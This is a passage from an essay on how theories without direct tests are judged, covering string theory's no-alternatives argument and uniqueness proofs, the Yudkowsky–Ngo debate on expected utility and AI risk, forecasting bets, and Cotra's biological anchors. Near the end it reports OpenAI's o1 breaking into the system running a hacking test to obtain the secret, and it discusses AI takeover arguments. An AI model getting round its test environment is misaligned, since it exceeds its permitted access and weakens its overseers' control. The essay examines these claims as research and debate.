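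| A search that is equally likely to be good or poor finds none | 0.26 |
| A good search finds none | 0.33 |
| Two independent good searches find none | 0.42 |
| A search certain to succeed if there are many rivals finds none | 0.50 |

Even the best search cannot raise the probability above 0.5 in this example, because a theory with few rivals may still be wrong. A second search helps only if it could have found rivals that the first one missed, so searches by a thousand physicists with the same training may provide little more evidence than a search by one of them.

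Dawid and colleagues themselves point out that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. The third row illustrates this. In this example, the probability that the search was poor rises from 0.50 to 0.63, a proportionally larger increase than in the probability of the theory.

The starting probabilities also matter a great deal. If the probability that few rivals exist is 0.01 instead of 0.3, a good search raises the theory's probability only from 0.104 to 0.112. The philosopher Tushar Menon argued in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that the argument is significant only if people choose these starting probabilities in an implausible way. Dawid replied, in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, that the values it needs are reasonable in a successful research field. The dispute therefore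 depends on whether string theory belongs to such a field, which meta-induction is meant to show.

### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence as well as their own did and that later scientists accepted. One of his examples is August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist who tried to explain how a single fertilised egg produces both muscle and nerve. Weismann thought each kind of cell received only part of the hereditary material. It did not occur to him that nearly every cell might keep all of it and use different parts.

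This differs from the older complaint that most past theories turned out to be false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Stanford's version as the deeper challenge to scientific realism, the view that successful theories are probably true. Stanford's version also directly challenges the no-alternatives argument, since it suggests that searches often find no alternatives even when many exist. In the example above, this would move us from the good search towards the poor one. Fusion, for example, was an unconceived alternative to Kelvin's account of the Sun.

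Dawid could reply that the argument concerns only rival theories that predict different results for a given set of experiments. Scientists can therefore trust a theory's predictions for those experiments without claiming that nobody will ever replace it. Newton's mechanics, for instance, is still reliable for most engineering.

Dawid also relies on the record of particle physics. If many theories could have explained the data equally well, physicists would have been very lucky to pick one whose new predictions came true. They picked such theories several times in the second half of the twentieth century, most famously with the Higgs boson, so there were probably few serious rivals in those cases. Dawid and colleagues suggest using this record to estimate how many rivals a new theory of the same kind has.

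This is a good answer to the charge that scientists in every field are equally bad at thinking of alternatives. It is less convincing for string theory, because the experiments that might distinguish it from its rivals involve energies about 10¹⁷ times the Higgs boson's mass-energy. A record of success at low energies may not extend that far. The record also depends on which theories we count. The simplest grand unified theory, SU(5), was an elegant extension of successful particle physics in the 1970s, and it predicted that protons decay. Experiments in the 1980s showed that protons do not decay nearly as fast as the theory required.

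### Testability, money and training

In *Defend the Integrity of Physics* (*Nature*, 2014), the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk argued that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including SU(5), and that scientists should not relax the requirement of testability just because a theory is elegant and explains a lot. They also feared that relaxing it would make science harder to defend from public attack.

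Dawid replies that he never proposed to replace experiments. A theory can become more probable without being established, and meta-induction works only because scientists have tested other theories. Dawid and colleagues even say that nobody could use test results to measure the strength of the no-alternatives argument in philosophy, because philosophical theories have no such results. This answers the charge that he wants science without tests. But "confirmation" was an unfortunate word for something that may raise a probability from 0.22 to 0.23, because most people take the word to mean that the matter is nearly settled.

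The physicist Carlo Rovelli made a related objection in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He accepted that scientists use such arguments for the "preliminary appraisal" of theories, but thought that only empirical evidence should convince them, because people collect arguments for whatever they already believe. On this view, Dawid's arguments help physicists decide which theories to pursue, in Laudan's terms, but not which to accept. Rovelli's rule seems too strict in general, since the case for a Higgs boson was good before experiments detected one in 2012, but it is sensible when the people judging the evidence have spent their careers on the theory.

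Critics also doubt that physicists have searched properly. In 2006 Lee Smolin, a physicist who works on other approaches to quantum gravity, argued in *The Trouble with Physics* that string theorists dominated hiring and funding in the United States and that young researchers took a serious risk by working on anything else. Wolchover reports that people in the field still disagree about whether string theory is worth studying. The model allows for the critics' doubt, because *D* includes the resources available to the searchers. If there was little money for alternatives, a failure to find them is weak evidence that they don't exist.

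String theory does have alternatives, including loop quantum gravity and asymptotic safety. They compete with it as attempts at a quantum theory of gravity, but they do not generally try to derive all the other particles and forces from the same ingredients, as string theory does. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), the physicist Daniele Oriti points out that cautious scientists seldom claim there is no alternative at all. They usually make the much weaker claim that a theory is the best available. He would rather have physicists develop more rivals. This would also improve Dawid's evidence, because a failed search for alternatives is stronger evidence when many people have seriously tried to find them.

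### Does string theory follow from general principles?

Physicists have recently been studying what would make string theory unavoidable. They start with general requirements, such as that probabilities add up to one, and try to deduce the formula for a *scattering amplitude*, which they use to calculate how likely each outcome of a collision is. They call this *bootstrapping*. Most of the results so far concern the "tree-level" amplitude, an approximation that leaves out rarer versions of the collision.

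Cheung and colleagues began with a general result. An amplitude has sharp peaks at energies that match the masses of particles. They proved that, for very heavy particles, the strength of these peaks must drop to zero at particular values of the momentum exchanged. They then made two further assumptions. *Ultrasoftness* means that collisions exchanging a lot of momentum become extremely rare as the energy rises, which forces the strength to have infinitely many zeros. *Minimal zeros* means that it has no others. From these assumptions they deduced that the squares of the particle masses rise in equal steps and that the amplitude is

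A(*s*, *t*) = Γ(−*s*)Γ(−*t*) / Γ(−*s* − *t*),

where *s* is the square of the collision energy, *t* measures the momentum exchanged, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. This is the formula Gabriele Veneziano wrote down in 1968, from which string theory grew.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because physicists already knew that strings are ultrasoft. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and long-standing critic of string theory, told Wolchover that using this property to derive strings was "sophistry". Cheung and colleagues call minimal zeros their "least conservative condition" and accept that extra zeros would not make an amplitude inconsistent. They have therefore shown that strings give the simplest amplitude of this kind, but not that it is the only possible one.

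Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, avoided assuming ultrasoftness. They started with a theory of particles and forces without gravity, in which particles with different spins are related by the greatest possible amount of supersymmetry. Physicists can normally add corrections to such a theory with adjustable coefficients. By studying collisions that involve six particles, Elvang and colleagues found that many of these coefficients are not free. Two of them, for example, must satisfy

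*g*²*a*₂ = (2/5)*a*₀²,

where *g* is the strength of the force. In Veneziano's formula, with suitable units, *a*₀ = *g*²π²/6 and *a*₂ = *g*²π⁴/90, which fit exactly. When they added standard requirements on probabilities and high-energy behaviour, their numerical limits closed in on Veneziano's formula. They also had to assume that certain collisions look the same in a mirror. Without that assumption, at least one known theory without strings remains possible.

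In *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (October 2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues replaced the numerical evidence with a proof, under stated assumptions, for theories without gravity. With gravity, they found that another amplitude survives, in which particles of a single mass have infinitely many different spins. To exclude it, they had to assume that only finitely many spins occur at the lowest mass. There is good reason to assume this because, as Cheung and colleagues note, such an infinite set would behave like an object of unlimited size. But the proof needs this extra assumption for theories with gravity, and gravity is the main reason for wanting string theory.

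A uniqueness proof is better evidence than a failed search for alternatives because it depends on imagination only in the choice of assumptions. If physicists could prove that all of string theory follows from certain principles, the theory would be at least as probable as those principles taken together. So far they have derived only a few of its amplitudes, and nature does not have the supersymmetry that Elvang and colleagues assumed. Pedro Vieira, who co-wrote an early paper of this kind, told Wolchover that the result probably extends to the real world but may be impossible to prove there.

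Astrid Eichhorn, who works on asymptotic safety, questions the more basic assumption that it makes sense to talk about particles scattering at very short distances, because space there may be too far from flat. Grant Remmen, one of Cheung's co-authors, replied that any full theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens in flat space. He may be right, but a theory can do that without satisfying the other assumptions. Hirosi Ooguri, a string theorist at Caltech, suggested using the proofs to look for rivals to string theory by asking which assumption to drop, which would be a more systematic search than physicists have managed so far.

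### What observations can rule out

Experiments have tested some versions of string theory. If some of the extra dimensions were unusually large, the LHC could have enough energy to produce particles that are evidence of strings. By 2020, its CMS experiment had excluded such particles up to masses of about 7,900 GeV. Most string theorists never expected to see them at those energies, so the result hardly affects the theory as a whole.

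The absence of supersymmetric particles at the LHC is a more serious disappointment, since many string theorists had hoped to find them. Rovelli counts such results as evidence against the theory. The strength of that evidence depends on how firmly the theory predicted the particles. If the probability of finding them was 0.5 if string theory is true and 0.1 if it is false, their absence would lower a belief of 0.22 in the theory to about 0.14. But string theory doesn't predict the energy at which supersymmetry should appear, so its defenders can reasonably argue for a smaller reduction, though they cannot then claim that finding the particles would have strongly supported the theory.

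Something similar happened with dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. *Landscapes at Colliders* (2025) recalls that physicists had hoped string theory would explain why empty space has no energy. In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, which suggests that empty space does have energy. Many theorists then argued that, among the enormous number of universes possible in string theory, a few would have about the right amount. *Wavefunction Collapse in String Theory* (2026) also describes the theory as "considerably less settled" for an accelerating universe like ours than for the simpler universes that string theorists understand best.

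Newer measurements might provide a better test. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, combined with other surveys, hint that the density of dark energy has fallen by about 10% over the last several billion years. A real decline would fit a 2018 conjecture by some string theorists that a stable universe with constant, positive dark energy is impossible. However, the decline is not yet certain, and nobody has proved the conjecture. Other string theorists have explained constant dark energy, so the theory could be compatible with either result. The measurement would test string theory itself only if someone first proved that the theory allows just one of the two results.

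## Yudkowsky and Ngo on theories that have made no predictions

String theorists can describe a decisive experiment, even though nobody can build the collider it requires. Researchers who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic are in a more awkward position, because they think the decisive test might kill everyone. They have to argue from theory, and other people have to decide how far to trust their arguments.

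Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the "diamondoid bacteria" scenario, debated Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, in late 2021. They held the debate by text chat on Discord. Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's research institute moderated, and the institute published the transcripts almost unedited. Yudkowsky used expected utility theory to argue that a sufficiently capable AI will, by default, pursue goals coherently. Ngo asked what the theory had ever successfully predicted.

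### From expected utility to dangerous AI

A *utility function* U gives each possible outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome *o* is if the agent takes that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*).

An agent should choose an even chance of 100 utility or nothing over a certain 40, because the gamble's expected utility is 50.

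In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that preferences must not run in a circle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again, three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the way to understand utility was to work through a few dozen such cases.

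The argument about AI needs several more steps. Training that rewards success on hard, unfamiliar problems should weed out systems that waste resources like this. The systems that remain will weigh plans by their likely results, which Yudkowsky calls *consequentialism*. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system whose goals differ from ours would have reason to take our resources and stop us from interfering.

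The theorem alone doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous. If an "outcome" can be a complete history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely the one that assigns 1 to the history in which the system does exactly what it does and 0 to every other. Even a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function in this sense. To conclude that an AI would be dangerous, we also have to assume that its utility depends on simpler features of the world, such as how much money it has, across many situations.

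Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of a sense of honour. Yudkowsky suggested that an observer might see honour as helping the agent towards some goal. This is often true of people, since a good reputation can be worth more than the money. But if the theory fits both taking the money and refusing it, neither choice is evidence for the theory until someone specifies the goal.

### Ngo asks for a prediction

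During a session on AI capability gains, Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of an hour discussing what would count as evidence. Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics supported expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because creatures that evolved to survive on the savanna had gone on to reach the Moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for successful predictions.

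Yudkowsky offered some ordinary predictions. People want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, that person will look for another. He thought these predictions impressed no one only because people already knew them from common sense. Evolutionary psychology, he said, predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but without evolution there would be no reason for animals to want sex rather than, say, to roll down hills.

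Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. He considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this. He also thought that a deep theory should prove useful in unexpected places, as the theory of evolution had. He said it would be strange if a theory that supports such strong claims about future AI yielded no new predictions that we can check today.

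Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and people have already seen what both did. He argued that anyone who refuses to reason from old facts will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who has to guess which way is north, and who should still walk, though with less confidence than someone with a map. He added that they would not have been debating his claim if it had been as secure as thermodynamics.

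Yudkowsky was right that old facts can support a theory. By Worrall's standard, though, these facts count for little, because his idea of general intelligence draws heavily on human beings. The Moon landing also shows only that one optimisation process once produced creatures that can plan for conditions far outside those that shaped them. It is little evidence of how often this happens, or of whether training a neural network resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

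### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, becomes better at redesigning itself, and quickly surpasses humans. Over the next decade AI advanced rapidly in a different way, as people trained larger neural networks with more computing power. Ngo was also cautious because he thought Yudkowsky had trusted a powerful abstraction too much in that debate and might be doing so again.

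Yudkowsky disagreed. In his view, nothing had refuted his claim that self-improvement would take AI much further once it was already very capable. He thought his mistake was focusing on an interesting route to powerful AI and missing a duller one that came first, so his argument was correct but about the wrong subject.

Ngo replied that the correct argument becomes incorrect if it depends on an unstated premise that nothing else will happen first. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such premises. Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age had failed in much the same way, because of its assumptions, not its mathematics.

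Ngo argued that the claim that consequentialist AI will lead to extinction also needs a premise that nothing will make the abstraction of consequentialism much less relevant before then. He thought that someone told in 2008 that AI was about to have a surprising revolution should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to AI's future, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution might come, but thought it unreasonable to count on one that happened to bring the benefits people needed.

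This is a good answer to someone who plans on being rescued, but a weaker defence of very high confidence, because an unknown development could make the argument fail even if nobody predicted which part would go wrong.

### Neptune and probability theory

In comments after the transcript came out, Ngo wrote that most attempts at a deep theory covering many subjects are too vague even to be wrong. He argued that expected utility is well defined for bets with stated odds and prizes, but that applying it to any intelligent system might be more like applying fluid dynamics to the economy on the grounds that money flows. An impressive advance prediction would help him tell whether Yudkowsky had a precise idea or only a suggestive metaphor.

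Yudkowsky thought Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity describes how the world happens to be, and in 1846 astronomers used it to find Neptune by calculating the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Probability theory has led to no such discovery, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. Yudkowsky put expected utility in the same group as probability. He wrote that we should ask how we know that a particular thing in the world resembles the abstraction.

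Yudkowsky was right about the theorem, since no observation could refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. But because the proof doesn't depend on observation, it cannot show that trained neural networks will resemble its ideal agent. Arithmetic is certain, yet two litres of water and two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four litres of mixture, because the molecules pack together more closely. We have to measure the mixture to find out whether adding the volumes gives the right total. Yudkowsky's claim about AI also depends on how real systems behave, so it is fair to ask for predictions from it, even if it is not fair to ask for them from the theorem.

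John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, supported Yudkowsky. He thought theories that generalise well share a recognisable pattern, so someone with enough practice can pick them out before they have been applied to new cases. He admitted he had no quick way to show others the pattern. He recommended studying physics and economics, then looking for uses of their ideas that don't resemble any of the standard examples.

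Many scientists seem to develop this kind of taste, and it helps them decide what to work on. Wentworth's claim could be tested by showing people unfamiliar theories from the history of science and asking them to guess which ones later proved useful elsewhere. But recognising that a theory is general doesn't tell us whether it applies to the case in hand. Fourier's theory of heat is one of the most general in physics, and Kelvin was right to admire it.

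### Would a bacterium waste energy?

Wentworth also offered a class of predictions, as Ngo had asked. Bacteria can often turn one chemical, A, into another, B, and back again. If the round trip uses up energy, a bacterium should not make both conversions at once. Expected utility theory extends this to any number of chemicals. At any given time, we should be able to assign each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

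Suppose that turning A into B uses up one molecule of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and that turning B back into A uses none. Write *v* for the value of a molecule, and treat spent ATP as worthless. The cell should allow the first reaction only if

*v*(A) + *v*(ATP) ≤ *v*(B),

and the second only if

*v*(B) ≤ *v*(A).

Adding the two gives *v*(ATP) ≤ 0. So if energy is worth anything to the cell, the cell should suppress at least one of the reactions. A cell that ran both would be like the person who paid three pennies to end up with A again.

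Wentworth had not looked up whether this was true, so he called it an advance prediction. Biochemists had studied such "futile cycles" for decades. Cells do usually suppress one direction while the other is running, though some bacteria burn off energy they cannot use for growth. Wentworth had allowed for exceptions, because a cell might spend energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly. In those cases he predicted that researchers would find some benefit they had overlooked. If they looked hard and found none, he said, it would be a very big strike against the theory.

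One commenter objected that no result could refute a theory with this escape route. Wentworth's second prediction partly meets the objection, because it commits him to finding something specific. But biologists can nearly always suggest a benefit for something an organism does, so the prediction is only as strict as their standard for accepting a suggested benefit.

A more serious problem is that natural selection predicts the same thing without utility theory. Bacteria that waste scarce energy leave fewer descendants. Wentworth himself called the predictions trivial for anyone who understands the theory deeply. Even a perfect result would therefore be weak evidence that expected utility adds anything.

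The result would be even weaker evidence about AI. A bacterium can use its energy efficiently without planning ahead or caring what happens to the world outside. The result would support the modest principle that a long process of selection tends to remove the kinds of waste it penalises. Yudkowsky needs the much stronger principle that training on many tasks produces a system with its own goals, which it pursues in situations unlike its training, and nothing in the bacterium corresponds to that.

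### What Yudkowsky did predict

In a later session on scientific reasoning, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for predictions about AI itself. Ngo asked whether, between 2008 and 2015, Yudkowsky had made any predictions about what AI would be able to do before it matched humans in general. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind and that his model did not imply that he should be able to make them. He credited Dario Amodei, who had helped develop the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, with something like an advance prediction of what it could do.

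Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 did a great deal of "shallow" thinking, while inventing a new science would require deep thinking, which he considered much more dangerous. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like the board game Go, where a computer could succeed by shallow means once people had found new techniques. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, and would have been very surprised if frontier mathematics proved harder for AI than inventing nanotechnology.

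AI systems have so far proved major theorems but not built Drexler's machines, which is the order both men expected. But nobody can say whether the proofs were shallow, because neither man gave a way to measure depth other than seeing what turned out to be difficult. Yudkowsky recognised this problem, noting that when AI does something early, people learn partly that AI is advancing quickly and partly that the task needed less thought than they had supposed. He could imagine a system doing science with 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute, though he thought this unlikely.

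Some of Yudkowsky's other remarks are easier to check. In the earlier session he said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. Two months later he softened this to a very tentative guess. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars in several cities, so the guess was wrong. He also said he would not be surprised to see online anime companions holding impressively humanlike conversations, and several companies now offer them. Neither result is strong evidence for or against expected utility theory, because he did not derive either forecast from it.

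Soares thought Yudkowsky's model did make one firm prediction, that humanity would not spend long with AI that falls between shallow pattern-matching and dangerous planning. Yudkowsky wouldn't commit to that. He later said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which AI could dramatically increase world output and people used it to do so. Economists could check this second prediction with ordinary statistics. But it rests partly on his view that regulation would keep people from using such systems, so if it failed, he might only have been wrong about governments.

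### Garfinkel on the track record

If a theory can't be tested directly, people may fall back on how often its author has been right. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did this in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought many people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk, and he described Yudkowsky's track record as mixed at best.

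Garfinkel's oldest examples came from Yudkowsky's youth. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Two years later he thought his small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cited the debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a small project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world without needing enormous computing power. His examples also included arguments that used theorems about coherent preferences to show that AI would be dangerous. Garfinkel thought these arguments had claimed more than the theorems could support.

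Defenders replied that the list left out Yudkowsky's successes, especially his taking advanced AI seriously when very few people did. They also thought it unfair to include what he wrote at 20, since he had long ago told readers to ignore his early work. Yudkowsky had already told Ngo that, in his view, AI had advanced faster than Hanson's arguments in their debate allowed, but for a reason neither he nor Hanson had stressed.

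The complaints about age and selection are both reasonable. The examples from 1999 and 2001 are weak evidence of someone's judgment two decades later, and nobody can work out a success rate from a list of failures. But Garfinkel's conclusion does not depend on a success rate. He was arguing against deferring to one person's confidence, and a few prominent forecasts that were confident and wrong are relevant to that. They do not show that the argument about coherent goals is wrong. People have to judge that argument on its merits.

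### The Olympiad bet

A better record would come from forecasts that two people state in advance, with probabilities. Yudkowsky made one such forecast against Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual transition to powerful AI than Yudkowsky does. The forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days.

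In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. If an AI succeeded, an observer who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, since 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. If none did, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano at first endorsed this rule, then softened it because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

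In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard, which meant Yudkowsky had won. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI said its model had worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools.

People had to agree on what counted before the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* could be settled. Traders had disagreed about whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if its makers could show that it had not seen them. Christiano ruled this out because the system had to exist before the contest. The market resolved in December 2025, after he confirmed the result.

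Christiano had also given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and he was narrowly right. His rule for choosing that problem usually picked number 6, but picked number 3 if that was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved number 6, which only five students had solved. But number 6 was algebra that year and number 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked number 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. In 2025 the rule picked number 6, and both companies' systems failed on it.

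Even the gold was less informative than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the American team's coach. The five problems the new systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from a different contest. A contest with more problems of middling difficulty would have been a better test, and the systems might not have won gold in it. Epoch AI thought the main achievement was reliability, because the systems produced five complete proofs without a logical gap, with only one attempt at each.

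Yudkowsky also beat only one opponent. In early 2022 a trader on the same market sold shares until the price fell from 58% to 40%, still far above Yudkowsky's 16%. By the rule Christiano used, someone who had forecast 40% should gain on Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.5.

Christiano had warned that the bet would settle little about the theories behind it. He called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he said a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are large changes, but they concern the speed of progress, and a system can win a medal whether or not it pursues goals of its own.

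Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a better question. Christiano wanted something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could be surprisingly right, but they found no clear disagreement that would be resolved "before the end of days". Yudkowsky pointed out that he had named several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, and then he would have little use for the winnings.

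### Do present models count?

Yudkowsky had given Ngo one advance prediction from the theory. He said that a large neural network trained until it could solve many new problems would tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and would use roughly the product of the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. This was hard to check in 2021, but researchers can now at least look for signs of it.

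In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of possible outcomes. The larger models' choices were more consistent, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the values they placed on its outcomes. Yudkowsky's prediction would lead us to expect both results. But the questions were hypothetical, and consistent answers do not show that a model acts on the same preferences when given a task.

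In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares used AI models' actions as evidence, as well as their answers. In one hacking test, OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a computer and retrieve a secret, but the computer had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started the computer itself and had it print out the secret. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that this is what wanting something looks like from the outside. The example shows that the model persisted within one task, but not that it had any goal that lasted after the task ended.

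*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, provides some evidence against Yudkowsky's picture. They separated mistakes that a model repeats consistently from mistakes that vary between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that varied, and in several experiments larger models were less consistent than smaller ones. They suggested that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, a system with a consistent goal can still make inconsistent mistakes, just as a chess player who always wants to win can blunder differently in every game.

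One objection to Ngo's side of the debate had been that he never said how expected utility theory would fail. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he proposed an alternative that treats a mind as a coalition of parts with their own goals, rather than as a single maximiser. A rival theory makes the original easier to test, because researchers can look for cases where the two theories' predictions differ.

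Yudkowsky's supporters can say that his theory was always about much more capable systems, so today's well-behaved or muddled models are weak evidence against it. He defended this kind of reasoning in a 2024 parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, about a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with money from later ones. The scheme's spokesman points to years of prompt payments and calls the doubters' claim unfalsifiable because they can't say when the scheme will collapse. Suppose a Ponzi scheme has a 20% chance of collapsing in any two years and an honest fund has a 1% chance. Two years of payments are then only about 1.2 times as likely from an honest fund as from a Ponzi scheme (0.99 / 0.80).

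The arithmetic is sound, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks a few years of helpful chatbots refute the theory. But the doubters in the parable know how Ponzi schemes end because many have collapsed before, and nobody has a comparable record for superhuman AI. The reply also limits what supporters can claim from present models. If o1's persistence makes the theory more probable, then finding no such behaviour would have made it less probable, at least slightly. Supporters could make the theory easier to test by saying in advance how capable a system must become before continued incoherence counts heavily against it.

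## The biological anchors forecast of AI timelines

In December 2021, shortly after his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky attacked the best-known forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra had written it the year before as a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a *transformative* AI, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median date was about 2050. Researchers can already check several of the numbers behind the forecast, even though that date is still far off.

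### Six estimates from biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra measured computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, so she tried to estimate how much computation had gone into producing one. She did this in six ways, which she called anchors, and the table gives her median for each.

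| Anchor | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
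| Network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the three network anchors got 65% of the weight, including 30% for the medium horizon. Cotra gave 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors and 5% to the lifetime anchor, whose estimate she thought was much too low because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The last 10% covered the possibility that even the largest estimate was too low.

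For the network anchors she used the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*.

*F* is the computation the network performs while processing as much information as a person does in one second. She put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she thought the network designs of 2020 were less efficient. *N* is the number of training examples, which rises with the number of *parameters*, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. She expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

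*H* is the *effective horizon length*, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word of a text and years for running a company. If training takes 3 × 10¹³ examples, a horizon of 30 seconds gives about 10³¹ FLOP and one of a year gives about 10³⁷. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

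### From computation to a date

Cotra combined three trends to estimate when a project could afford so much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, better algorithms would halve the computation needed.

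The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also ran the model with more cautious and more aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probabilities for 2036 as 2% in the cautious version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

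Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that she had concentrated on its structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux". She asked people not to spread its main graphs on social media. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her own median for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. She explained that she now had a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI in mind and found training with short horizons more plausible.

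### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thought better numbers could not fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he argued that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. The brain doesn't help with the other two, because evolution built it by methods quite unlike an engineer's.

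Yudkowsky compared Cotra's reasoning to an argument about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should have arrived when computers first drew 20 watts. We know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways, so the comparison can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thought that brains and AI systems use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison based on computation only because they know less about it.

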